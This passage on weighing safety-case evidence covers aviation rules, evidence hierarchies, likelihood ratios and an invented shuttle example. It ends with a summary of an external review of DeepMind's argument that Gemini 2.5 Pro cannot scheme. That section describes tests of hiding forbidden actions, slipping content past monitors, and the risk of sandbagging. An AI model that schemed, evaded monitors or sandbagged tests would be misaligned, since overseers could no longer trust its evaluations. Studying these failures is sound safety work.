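The mark for the maps is in brackets because the maps explain 200 individual detections, and the club cautions that even a large number of individual explanations can't explain an algorithm's general behaviour.

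### Objectives and means of compliance in aviation

Aviation regulators often publish a requirement together with an acceptable means of compliance, which is a way of meeting the requirement that the regulator has already said it will accept. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, follows this pattern by setting out provisions together with the means of compliance EASA anticipates. The latest version, Proposed Issue 03, is a draft that EASA put out for comment until 12 August 2026.

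The formal rules EASA proposed on 10 November 2025 follow the same pattern. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) lists acceptable means of compliance and guidance material beside the detailed specifications. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026, that the agency had not responded to them by September, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

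A matrix built on such rules must also list the means of compliance the developer chose for each objective. A developer who follows the club's guidance has to justify the method from scratch. If the developer uses an accepted means, the regulator has already done part of that work, and the assessor mainly checks that the developer followed the method and that it suits this system.

The columns would differ too. EASA's paper has a chapter on organisations that includes staff competence, which the club leaves out, so the labellers' training record might fit in one matrix but not the other.

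EASA uses "level" in a different sense, to describe how work is divided between people and machines. AI assists people at Level 1, cooperates with them under their oversight at Level 2, and operates with little or no human intervention at Level 3. The proposed rules cover Levels 1 and 2. A driverless shuttle would be at Level 3 if it were an aircraft, and so far only the draft concept paper addresses that level.

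### Evidence from the wrong level

A mark in the matrix can mislead if the item describes a component and the objective concerns the whole system in use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, examine this problem for language models. Alignment here means, roughly, that a system does what people want of it. They distinguish four levels at which someone can collect evidence about it:

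- Model: properties that training produces in the model.
- Response: the quality of single outputs to fixed inputs.
- Interaction: conduct over a whole exchange, such as asking for missing details.
- Deployment: the system at work in an organisation, with its policies and human oversight.

They write the behaviour B of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (including its instructions, memory, tools and screen), and C is the context (who uses the system, for what, and under whose supervision). In their example, a hospital uses one model in two ways. One version passes a question about drug interactions straight to the model and returns the first answer, while the other makes the model ask about current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Both versions have the same M, so no test of M alone can tell them apart, even though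 the difference would matter a great deal to a doctor.

In the first of two studies that accompany the argument, trained coders examined ten benchmarks and one test of automated judges. None of the eleven scored whether an answer helps the user to check it. One comparison suggests that real-world data alone do not make a deployment-level test. Chatbot Arena, which collects users' preferences in live conversations, earned some credit on four of the eight dimensions, while Arena-Hard, which reuses prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, earned some on one.

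In the second study, Vishwarupe and colleagues tried four kinds of scaffolding on three models and collected 180 transcripts. An instruction to support checking brought one model to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another. A developer who swaps models therefore can't assume the old scaffolding will still work.

The coders agreed on 92% of the cells in the main audit, but they scored what benchmarks measure, not how well benchmark scores predict behaviour in use. The audit therefore does not show how large an error an assessor would make by relying on a response-level score. Similarly, the formula shows that M does not determine B, but it does not show how much M narrows B down.

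Evidence collected in deployment may not fit the claim it is used to support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses records from self-driving vehicles on public roads. California had firms report their test mileage and their disengagements, which are interruptions of automated driving during a test. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each firm's activity, not as comparisons between firms, but people can easily use them to rank firms.

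Such a ranking can go wrong. Suppose that during a month's trial, the safety driver on a town's shuttle takes over 6 times and the driver on a rival's shuttle takes over twice. The town's shuttle meets 12,000 pedestrians and the rival's meets 1,000, so the town's has the lower rate, at 0.5 takeovers per 1,000 encounters compared with 2 for the rival's. Even these rates don't settle which shuttle is safer, because one driver may be more nervous, one route may have more parked buses, and the two firms may record different events as takeovers.

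Lin and colleagues identify these problems as mismatches in exposure, in what the measure stands for, in operating conditions, and in how events enter the record. They add a governance mismatch, since the operator usually has the best data and also an interest in the result. They propose an "evaluation contract", which states the claim first and then the evidence it would need. They cite a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. The study had the mileage figures that public crash reports lack, but Waymo was involved, so independent replication would be valuable. Nobody has yet tested the contract, though the mismatches do appear in the driving data.

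### When a lower-level result carries upward

Vishwarupe and colleagues say that evidence about a model can support a claim about its deployment if the scaffolding and context are fixed or make no difference. An engineered system can sometimes meet the first condition. If the team tests the detector on recordings from the shuttle's own camera and route, and nobody alters the camera, software or route afterwards, the main remaining difference between the test and service is change in the street itself. Once someone fits a new lens, the team can no longer use the first condition to apply the test result to the shuttle in service.

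The proof about the braking program comes close to the second condition. It covers every report that the detector could send, so it holds in snow and at night. But it supports the safety objective only by showing that the program orders a stop if the detector reports a person within 12 metres. The objective also requires evidence that the detector will report a person at that distance and that the brakes will respond to the order.

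A developer can also use a calculation to link a result to a higher-level safety objective, as with the detector and backup brake in version A. The detector's miss rate is then one premise of the argument, which also requires evidence about the brake and about failures common to both.

When none of these approaches is secure, a small trial at the higher level can test the assumption. The image test found 0.6 misses per 1,000 encounters, which predicts 0.3 misses in 500 encounters on the route. If the trial found 3, luck would be a poor explanation, since a detector with the predicted rate would miss 3 or more people in fewer than 1 in 250 such trials. A trial with no misses would be much weaker evidence for the assumption than 3 misses would be against it, because a detector with five times the predicted miss rate would still get through 500 encounters without a miss about 22% of the time.

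## Ordering classes from weaker to stronger

The matrix shows which items bear on an objective, but it marks an image test and a road engineer's estimate the same way. An assessor also needs to know which to trust more. An evidence hierarchy, an idea from medicine, is meant to show this by ordering evidence classes from weaker to stronger.

### Ranked study designs in medicine

In 1979 a Canadian task force on routine health checks ranked the research behind its advice by study design. It put randomised trials first, then studies that compared patients without assigning treatment at random, and the opinions of respected authorities last. Randomised trials came first because people who choose a treatment often differ from people who don't. For example, observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy after the menopause protects the heart, perhaps because the women who took it were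 healthier to begin with. In 2002 a large American trial that assigned a combined hormone therapy at random found slightly more heart disease among the women who received it.

Design alone is a crude guide, since a randomised trial can be tiny or badly run. GRADE, a system that an international working group began to develop in 2000, therefore treats the rank as a starting point. Reviewers take all the studies on one outcome, such as heart attacks, and rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. If the question is whether a treatment works, randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, usually by one or two steps at a time, for any of five reasons:

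- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the result, for instance by losing track of many patients.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question.
- Imprecision: there are too few patients to rule out a different answer.
- Publication bias: researchers have probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

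Reviewers can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the studies' known flaws would have hidden the effect rather than created it. They give a reason for each change.

The starting rank of a type of study depends on the question. For questions about what usually happens to patients with a disease, GRADE reviewers start observational studies at a rating of high. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 table of levels ranks evidence separately for each kind of question. For the question of how common a disease is, it puts local surveys of random samples at the top. Anyone who proposes copying a medical hierarchy for AI therefore has to specify which one.

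### What the defence standard contains

In safety engineering, Part 1 of Issue 4 of UK Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), states the preference for objective evidence mentioned earlier but does not rank types of evidence. Its only explicit order of precedence is for ways to reduce risk. Contractors must eliminate a hazard if they can, then turn to engineered measures, and only then to measures that depend on people. That order doesn't apply to evidence. A lock that stops a vehicle's doors from opening in motion is a better safeguard than a warning notice, but a contractor may have worse evidence about the lock than about the notice.

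Part 1, which is mandatory, also requires diverse evidence. A strict ranking would discourage this, since a developer who collected only the top class would have only one kind of evidence. Part 2 gives guidance. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Standard 00-056 Part 2 Issue 6* shows that Issue 4 is no longer current, so anyone who cites the standard for an order of evidence should name the part and the issue.

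Engineers who have written about the standard have tended to discuss what makes evidence good without ranking its types. In *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4* (2009), Menon, Hawkins and McDermid offer a vocabulary for the factors that affect confidence in evidence and claims, and discuss examples of how those factors interact. At a one-day Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar, *What Makes Good Evidence for a Safety Case?* (2023), two engineers from the self-driving firm Oxa planned to cover how evidence varies from fully documented and traceable to less so. A ranking of classes misses this variation because it occurs within every class.

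### Two ladders for bias in AI systems

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) compares the AI field with early evidence-based medicine, before medicine had standard levels of evidence. It proposes two rankings of evidence for checking whether an AI system is biased. The first covers internal validity, the extent to which a model's behaviour results from its intended design rather than an uncontrolled factor. The second covers external validity, the extent to which the behaviour holds for other people, data and settings.

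| Level | Typical methods | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| I1 Metric-based | Accuracy and fairness scores on a given dataset | A number for one isolated task |
| I2 Process-aligned | Checks that data, model and objectives agree; conformity with a quality standard | A link between the number and the rest of development |
| I3 Formal and structural | Proofs, static analysis, tests that use knowledge of the internals | Reasoning about internal logic, beyond inputs and outputs |
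| I4 Integrated | Causal analysis, estimates of uncertainty, trade-offs between bias and robustness | Performance, robustness, bias and uncertainty considered together |
| E1 Simulated or synthetic | Simulation, artificial data, stress tests | Behaviour under controlled conditions |
| E2 Benchmark-based | Public benchmarks and leaderboards | Comparison with other systems |
| E3 Contextual and task-based | Pilots, trials with users, checks that the data cover the people and settings | Realistic conditions of use |
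| E4 Transparent or hybrid | Audits that combine external tests with a view of the internals | A link between internal mechanisms and real outcomes |
| E5 Continuous and longitudinal | Monitoring after release, incident reports, time between failures | Change over time in real operation |

Maghool and Ceravolo place methods on separate internal and external ladders, and a method can rank high on one and low on the other. A control group, which researchers shield from the system for comparison, reaches I4 because it isolates the system's effect, but only E1 or E2 because the comparison takes place in an experiment. A longitudinal study, which follows a system over months or years, reaches only I2 but E5. Merging the ladders would have required deciding whether a control group ranks above a longitudinal study, and the answer depends on whether someone wants to know what caused a bias or whether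 it will last.

A method's level can also depend on how it is used, so an assessor can't determine the level from the method's name alone. Comparing error rates between groups of people counts as I1 when someone reports the comparison in isolation, and as I4 when an analyst repeats it for subgroups across several datasets.

The external ladder is harder to accept as a single order. Maghool and Ceravolo say that strength rises with realism, transparency and persistence over time, but those qualities need not rise together. An audit of a model's internals (E4) ranks above a hospital pilot (E3) because the auditors can see inside the model, even though the audit could use less realistic conditions. That ranking may be right for someone tracing a bias to its source, but it seems wrong for someone who wants to know how nurses will use the tool.

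Maghool and Ceravolo call their ladders a first attempt, and they refer once to a level I5 that their table doesn't define. The ladders also concern bias, so an assessor who uses them for a braking system is extending them. The split between internal and external validity still seems worth keeping.

### A ladder that limits the claim

A ranking can also limit what a developer may claim from each class of evidence. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that write and repair code. A demonstration on chosen examples (E1) supports only the claim that the task is feasible. A controlled benchmark with fixed data, baselines and repeated runs (E2) supports a comparison under that benchmark's conditions. Tests in a real code repository that researchers can build and run (E3) support a claim that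 the system works on the projects sampled. Use by real people over time, with records of costs, incidents and maintenance (E4), supports a claim about usefulness and risk in the setting observed.

Each level also has a typical failure. Developers can cherry-pick demonstrations, and benchmark answers can leak into training data. Results in a repository may depend on hidden features of the software that runs the model. Even in operational use, the users may be unusual, and rare accidents may not have happened yet.

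This scheme makes overclaiming easier to spot. Lin, Zhou and colleagues report that the best baseline in the original study of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, solved 1.96% of them, and they give a figure of 78.4% from a later review. Versions of the benchmark, tools and methods of checking all changed in between, so each figure supports a claim only about its own set-up, and the rise can't be attributed to progress in models or any other single cause.

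Lin, Zhou and colleagues say that their levels are "not interchangeable". A large benchmark may give a more precise comparison than a small deployment, but the deployment provides more evidence about real use. They want developers to combine levels, which suggests that they don't consider the top level best in every respect.

They also show why a high score for one objective can't replace evidence about another. Their main measure is the share of tasks for which at least one of up to *k* attempts both works and passes the security checks. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each of 100 tasks, and its code works in 60 and is secure in 60. The number of tasks where the code both works and is secure could be anywhere from 20 to 60.

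### Categories that are not ranks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, also use the labels E1 to E4, but to show how directly a result tests a world model. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if a robot, vehicle or program takes a given action. They reviewed 163 works on such models and classed each result. E1 covers direct tests of the predictor. E2 covers tests of a neighbouring part, such as a controller. E3 covers tests of a whole system that don't isolate the world model's contribution, and E4 covers background material. They say that directness is "not a quality ranking".

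They separately record the furthest stage an outcome covers: the model's predictions, the plan chosen from them, the resulting behaviour, or sustained operation. A direct result may cover only the early stages. Tests of OccWorld, which predicts which parts of the space around a car other objects will occupy, count as E1 but cover only predictions and offline plans, so they don't establish that a car driven by those plans would be safe.

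Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a model can predict the next moment more accurately without improving control of a machine. They add that a formal guarantee holds only under its assumptions, and that a runtime safeguard that can block bad actions does not certify the underlying model.

| Label | Maghool and Ceravolo, external ladder | Lin, Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, directness |
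|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Simulation or synthetic data | Demonstration | Direct test of the world model |
| E2 | Benchmark | Controlled benchmark | Test of a neighbouring part |
| E3 | Pilot or realistic task | Real repository, with code that runs | Test of the whole system |
| E4 | Audit with a view of the internals | Operational use | Background |
| E5 | Long-term monitoring | None | None |

"E4 evidence" could mean an audit of the internals, a year of real use or a textbook, depending on the scheme. A safety case should describe the class in words, or at least name the scheme beside the label.

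Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, divide evidence into three layers, again without ranking safety evidence. Benchmarks give abstract knowledge of what a model can do, pilots and incident reports give contextual knowledge of one setting, and long studies across many sites give systematic knowledge of cumulative effects. They compare the first layer to laboratory results, the second to case reports and the third to disease surveillance in a population. A leader deciding whether to keep a tool may learn more from a case report than from another laboratory result, even though medical hierarchies usually put case reports near the bottom. In their example, benchmark scores suggest that a tool will save time, but a workplace study then finds that staff took on more tasks and worked more intensely. Schwartz and Waters describe their own testing programme, FRAME, so they have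 a stake in the third layer, but the distinction between the layers does not depend on that programme.

None of these schemes ranks evidence and also links it to both objectives and criticality. Lin, Zhou and colleagues come closest, because they tie levels to claims and sort software agents by authority, from read-only access (G0) up to actions that can affect shared code, passwords or live systems (G3). They say that evidence sufficient for G0 is not sufficient for G3, and they list added controls such as approval gates and the ability to undo changes. But when they set out these tiers, they don't say which level of evidence each one needs. DO-178C, the aircraft software guidance, adjusts objectives to criticality but doesn't rank classes of evidence.

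### For and against a fixed order

A fixed order has advantages. The developer knows before spending any money that a demonstration will count for less than a controlled test. Two assessors with the same documents start from the same ranking, and neither has to argue from first principles about each one. A developer whose field trial went badly will find reasons why simulation is the better guide, and would probably have found reasons for the opposite if the results had been reversed. This is harder to do when both sides have accepted an order beforehand.

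A fixed order has a drawback here too, because developers will aim for the label of a stronger class. Earlier, a calculation with "validation report" in its title was nearly mistaken for a test, and a fixed order gives developers more reason to use such titles. Developers also aim for good scores, and Maghool and Ceravolo warn that a model fitted too closely to a bias benchmark may learn the benchmark's quirks without becoming less biased.

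The main objection to a fixed order is that evidence can be strong in several ways, and the order has to put one of them first. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, but the property it covers may be narrow. The shuttle's braking proof doesn't cover people the detector misses, so a modest trial on the route gives the town better evidence about whether people will be safe. A more realistic test can also be less precise. The trial uses the real street but has few encounters, while the image test has many encounters but leaves out most of what happens on the street.

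A fixed order that puts the most important virtue first works if the claims are all of one kind, as they nearly are when doctors repeatedly ask whether a treatment helps. But a safety case contains claims about programs, error rates, labels, streets and staff, and the most important virtue varies among them. Realism is vital for a claim about how often the detector misses people, but for a claim about every possible input to a program it matters much less than completeness.

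### Does adjustment rescue the ranking?

GRADE lets reviewers lower the rating of evidence that is indirect or imprecise, but this doesn't answer the objection. Suppose an assessor adopts one order for all claims, with proofs at high, and applies it to the claim about missed pedestrians. The braking proof starts at high and loses two steps for indirectness, which leaves it at low. Even that rating is too high, because the proof has no bearing on how often the detector misses people and so shouldn't be on the scale at all.

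If the assessor starts field trials at high and proofs at low, the claim about the braking program causes a problem. The proof is the only item that covers every possible report, but it has to be raised two levels to reach the right grade. None of GRADE's three reasons for raising a rating fits, because they were made for estimates of an effect. Adjustment can correct a starting rank that is roughly right, but it works poorly when the rank was meant for a different question.

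An assessor who borrows from GRADE for safety work therefore needs to check relevance first, then choose the starting ranks separately for each kind of objective. The second change follows GRADE's own practice for treatment and prognosis. If the developer and assessor agree on the starting ranks before the results arrive, they keep most of the benefit of a fixed order, but they lose some speed because they need several short orders instead of one.

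The ranking still depends on judgement. One assessor may call a gap in the data serious and another very serious, which could change the final order. Their written reasons at least show where they disagree. A regulator could measure how much such disagreements affect the order by having several assessors rank the same folder separately and comparing the results.

### A procedure for ranking items

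The procedure below uses GRADE's four grades. The grade describes how good an item is as evidence about the objective, whether it counts for or against it. For example, a filming log could rank high as evidence that the test images don't cover winter.

1. Take one objective, stated as a claim, and apply the matrix's test of relevance. If the item fails it, write "no bearing" and stop.
2. Give each class a provisional rank for this kind of claim, before looking at the results.
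3. Lower an item by one step for a serious fault and two for a very serious one. The faults are careless or biased work, a mismatch with the system or its operating domain, too few observations, and signs that someone selected the results. Don't lower it for a fault that the provisional rank already reflects. Disagreement between items can wait until the assessor combines them.
4. Raise an item if the known flaws made the test harder to pass than real service would be, or if the result would be very surprising were the claim false, an idea that the likelihood ratio expresses as a number.
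5. Write a sentence for every move, and for every request to move that the assessor refused.

Wang and colleagues usefully summarise each study by its operating assumptions and system version, what the method changes, the measure and test data used, and the furthest outcome shown. If any of this information is missing, they mark the claim incomplete rather than infer what is missing.

### Four shuttle items, two objectives

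The details of this example are invented. The first objective is that the braking program issues a stop command whenever the detector reports a person within 12 metres. The second is that the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 encounters on the route in daylight.

The first claim covers every possible report, so proofs start at high and tests start at moderate. The second claim is about a rate among real people, so counts of real encounters start at high and counts of simulated encounters start at low.

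| Item | Braking program orders a stop | Detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about the braking program | High | No bearing |
| Simulation | Moderate | Very low |
| Four-week trial | Low | Low |
| Image test | No bearing | Moderate |

For the braking program, the proof keeps its rank because the assessor has confirmed that it covers the version installed in the shuttle and that the proof tool is sound. The simulation ran the real program, which received 50,000 reports of a person within 12 metres and ordered a stop every time. The simulation's computer-drawn streets don't lower its rank here, because the program processes reports rather than images. The trial drops one step because it produced only 40 such reports, though the program ordered a stop after each one. The image test did not include the braking program.

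For the miss rate, the order is reversed. The image test found 6 misses in 10,000 encounters. The assessor lowered its rank by one step because nearly all the images were taken on summer afternoons, and the shuttle also runs in low winter sun. The assessor considered lowering it another step because of the size of the test. A detector that missed 2 people in 1,000, twice the limit, would do this well in fewer than 1 in 3,000 such tests, but one only just over the limit would do so about 13% of the time. The assessor kept the rank as it was and recorded the decision as a close call.

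The developer asked the assessor to restore the step, pointing out again that the shuttle's camera takes many images per encounter. The assessor refused because the developer still had no evidence that the extra images give the detector new chances at detection.

The trial recorded no misses in 500 encounters, a lower rate than 6 in 10,000, but it loses two steps because a detector with twice the permitted miss rate would get through 500 encounters without a miss about 37% of the time. The simulation starts at low because its pedestrians are drawings, and it then loses a step because the artists drew only adults on foot.

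The simulation ranks above the trial for the braking program and below it for the miss rate, even though both bear on both objectives. No fixed order of simulations and field trials would therefore be right for both objectives. The ranks also depend on how the objective is worded. If the town extended the second objective to winter evenings, the image test would drop at least one more step, because it contains no images taken after dark. It would then rank level with the trial, or below it if the trial had included enough evening runs.

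## Weighing a single item against a claim

The assessor graded the shuttle's image test "moderate" for the claim about missed pedestrians. That grade compares the test with other items, but it doesn't measure how far the result should change anyone's mind about the claim. To judge that, the assessor has to ask whether this particular result would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

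Suppose the developer reports that the shuttle hit nobody in its first week. The report fits the claim that the shuttle is safe, but it should hardly change the town's opinion. A safe shuttle would very probably get through a week without hitting anyone, and a fairly dangerous one probably would too.

### The likelihood ratio

Write C for the claim, ¬C for the counterclaim that C is false, and E for the evidence. P(E | C) is the probability of seeing E if C is true. The likelihood ratio is then:

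LR = P(E | C) ÷ P(E | ¬C)

A ratio of 10 means the result is ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the result has no weight, and a ratio below 1 means the result counts against the claim.

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, used the logarithm of this ratio as his measure of the weight of evidence:

Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) ÷ P(E | ¬C)]

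On this scale a result with no weight scores 0, and the scores of independent results add up. In 1952 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure that runs from −1 to 1:

KO(C, E) = [P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C)] ÷ [P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C)]

This equals (LR − 1) ÷ (LR + 1), so it ranks items in the same order as Good's measure. But it separates strong items poorly. A ratio of 10 scores 0.82 and a ratio of 1,000 scores 0.998.

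The likelihood ratio doesn't by itself give the probability of the claim, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before seeing the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, discuss the standard medical example. A disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. The ratio for a positive result is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, so the odds of disease go from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. People asked for this probability answer 85% on average, perhaps because they are reporting how strongly the test points towards disease.

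Prior confidence also affects how strongly a machine's record supports a claim about it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that if engineers know nothing else about a system, *n* hours without a failure give only about a 50% chance of another *n*. If they already had good reason to be 95% confident that the system contained no critical faults, the same *n* hours make another 10*n* hours without a critical failure likely.

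A result can fit a claim and still count against it. I. J. Good invented a case in which we live in one of two worlds and want to know whether all ravens in ours are black. The first world has 100 black ravens, no other ravens, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random from our world, and it is a black raven. The chance of that is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and 1 in 1,000 in the second, so the ratio is about 0.1 and the black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black.

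### A hundred clean tests, then a thousand

The following figures are invented. The shuttle's developer buys a new set of recorded encounters, runs the detector on 100 of them, and finds no misses. The assessor wants to know how well this result distinguishes a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the limit for version A, from one that misses 1 in 100. We assume for now that the encounters are independent and as hard as those on the route.

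1. The better detector finds any one pedestrian with probability 0.999, so it finds 100 in a row with probability 0.999^100 ≈ 0.905.
2. The worse detector finds 100 in a row with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.366.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.905 ÷ 0.366 ≈ 2.5.

This is weak support. An assessor who initially thought the two miss rates equally likely would raise the probability of the lower one from 50% to 71%.

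The developer then runs the detector on 1,000 encounters and again finds no misses. The better detector would do this with probability 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368, and the worse one with probability 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043, so the ratio is now about 8,500. Each encounter without a miss multiplies the ratio by 0.999 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.009. A single miss would divide the ratio by ten, which would cancel the effect of about 254 encounters without a miss.

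The ratio depends heavily on which rival hypothesis the claim is compared with. A detector that misses 2 in 1,000 would miss nothing in 1,000 encounters with probability 0.135, so against that rival the ratio is only 0.368 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 2.7. "The claim is false" covers both rivals and many others. According to *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014), the log-likelihood ratio can distinguish only between a hypothesis and its negation, and comparing several hypotheses requires a more general measure. An assessor who lacks such a measure can at least state which rival each ratio uses.

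### A doubt about the test set

The assessor now learns that the firm that sold the recordings may have thrown out crowded or blurred footage. She puts the chance that the set contains no hard cases at 20%, whichever detector the developer has. In that event, she assumes, either detector would finish without a miss. There are now two ways to get a clean result, and she has to add them up:

1. For the better detector, the probability of 1,000 clean tests is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.368 ≈ 0.494.
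2. For the worse detector, it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.000043 ≈ 0.200.
3. The ratio is 0.494 ÷ 0.200 ≈ 2.5.

A 20% chance that the test was easy, which most people would call a modest doubt, lowers the ratio from 8,500 to 2.5, the value that 100 tests gave without any doubt. The worse detector had almost no chance of passing a fair test, so nearly all of its probability of passing now comes from the chance that the test was easy.

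More tests from the same set won't fix this problem. The table gives the rounded likelihood ratio for a run without misses, under three assumptions about the chance that the set has no hard cases.

| Tests without a miss | No doubt | 1% doubt | 20% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 37 | 24 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 8,500 | 37 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | About 10^39 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The fall in the last column occurs because neither detector would plausibly spot every person in 10,000 fair encounters. The better one should miss about 10 people and the worse one about 100. If these are the only two possibilities, a clean run mainly shows that the set was easy.

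The detector could be better than either, and the ratio would then be higher. A detector that misses 1 in 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of a clean run on 10,000 fair encounters, and the ratio in its favour over the 1 in 100 detector would be about 4.6. But with a 20% chance that the result would have been clean anyway, no detector can achieve a ratio above 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The developer would do better to pay someone to look through the recordings for people in dark coats. If that reduced the 20% to 1%, the existing 1,000 tests would have a ratio of 37.

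### How Assurance 2.0 uses these measures

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, developed Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. In its first full statement, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they argue that evidence must both support a claim and discriminate between it and its counterclaim. Considering the counterclaim also makes the developer imagine being wrong, which is a useful check on someone whose job is to build a case in favour. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to ask how probable the evidence is given the claim, P(E | C), rather than how probable the claim is given the evidence, P(C | E), because people usually find the first easier to judge.

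Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to a test oracle, which decides whether software has passed a test. The developer claims that the oracle is sound and offers as evidence its good performance on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed a little since then, and the assessor cannot tell from this evidence how the oracle handles the changed ones. They conclude that, without further information, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is zero and the evidence has no value.

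Giving the old results zero weight seems a little harsh. Any assessor would have counted it against the oracle if it had done badly on the previous version, so by the rules of probability, doing well must count at least slightly in its favour. A weight close to zero would be fairer, and would still stop the developer from relying on the old results.

The method also splits the use of evidence into two steps, first from the record to a claim about "something measured", and then from that to a claim about "something useful". Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the gap between the two claims with American bombers in the Second World War. The measurement covered only returning aircraft, which had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald inferred that planes with heavy engine damage had been lost, and that the armour should go where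 the survivors had few holes, not on the fuselage as the count seemed to suggest. For the shuttle, "the detector missed nobody in 1,000 recordings" is the measured claim, and the doubt about hard cases affects the step from there to any useful claim about the route.

An assessor accepts a useful claim once the weight of the evidence passes some threshold, though the method doesn't specify one. The method doesn't require numbers either, and in 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby advised against them in most cases, recommending judgements such as low, medium and high. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, still uses Good's measure to check whether evidence discriminates, and then uses P(C | E) to express confidence in the claim.

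An example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows why the check should come first. They model a program whose test oracle is poor. On their assumptions, correct software passes the tests 98.53% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.07% of the time, a ratio of about 3. Software that passes is 99.49% likely to be correct, but the same assumptions make it 98.51% likely to be correct before anyone runs a test. An executive who saw only the 99.49% figure might think the tests had been very informative. Bloomfield and Rushby then add a condition that the specification must be easy to test against. Correct software now passes 99.45% of the time and incorrect software 13.33%, so the ratio rises to about 7.5. They say they plucked the inputs "from the air", so the example illustrates how the measures behave but is no guide to real software.

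### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt by six outside reviewers to do this kind of weighing for a frontier model. They examined Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's and SaferAI, and each gave about a day a week for three months. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft.

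DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which covers knowing facts about its own deployment, using them and seeking more. DeepMind then offered test results to show that the tested model lacks at least one of these abilities at the required level.

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They answered on a five-point scale: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

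| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability in question | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

Two of the five stealth tests provided most of the evidence. In one, the model has to do something forbidden and then remove the traces. In the other, it has to get prohibited content past an active monitor. A model with excellent stealth should do much better on these than Gemini did, so Gemini's failures are fairly good evidence that it lacks such stealth. A third test, on breaking rules over a long task, is less informative because a model could also fail it through poor planning. The reviewers judged the last two tests to be weak evidence about stealth in particular, since the results could also reflect persuasiveness, speed or lax oversight.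 Elsewhere in the same review, they count those two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, which suggests that such judgements can be inconsistent even within one team.

The eleven situational-awareness tests were narrow. In nine of them, the model could finish its task only if it noticed that it had to change a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. The tests also ran mostly within single sessions, so they could not show what a model might learn about its situation from memory or from documents that staff gave it.

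This explains why support fell from moderate to weak as the claims grew broader. Gemini should fail these tests if it lacks the stealth that matters in deployment, but it might well fail them even if it could be stealthy enough in practice with better tools, wider permissions and weaker monitors. In the likelihood ratio for the broad claim, P(E | C) is high, but P(E | ¬C) is also fairly high.

The reviewers also raise the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging affects the ratio in the same way as the shuttle's easy recordings, because the reassuring result would appear whether or not the claim was true. The reviewers complain that DeepMind acknowledged the problem but gave no argument for ruling it out. More tests of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

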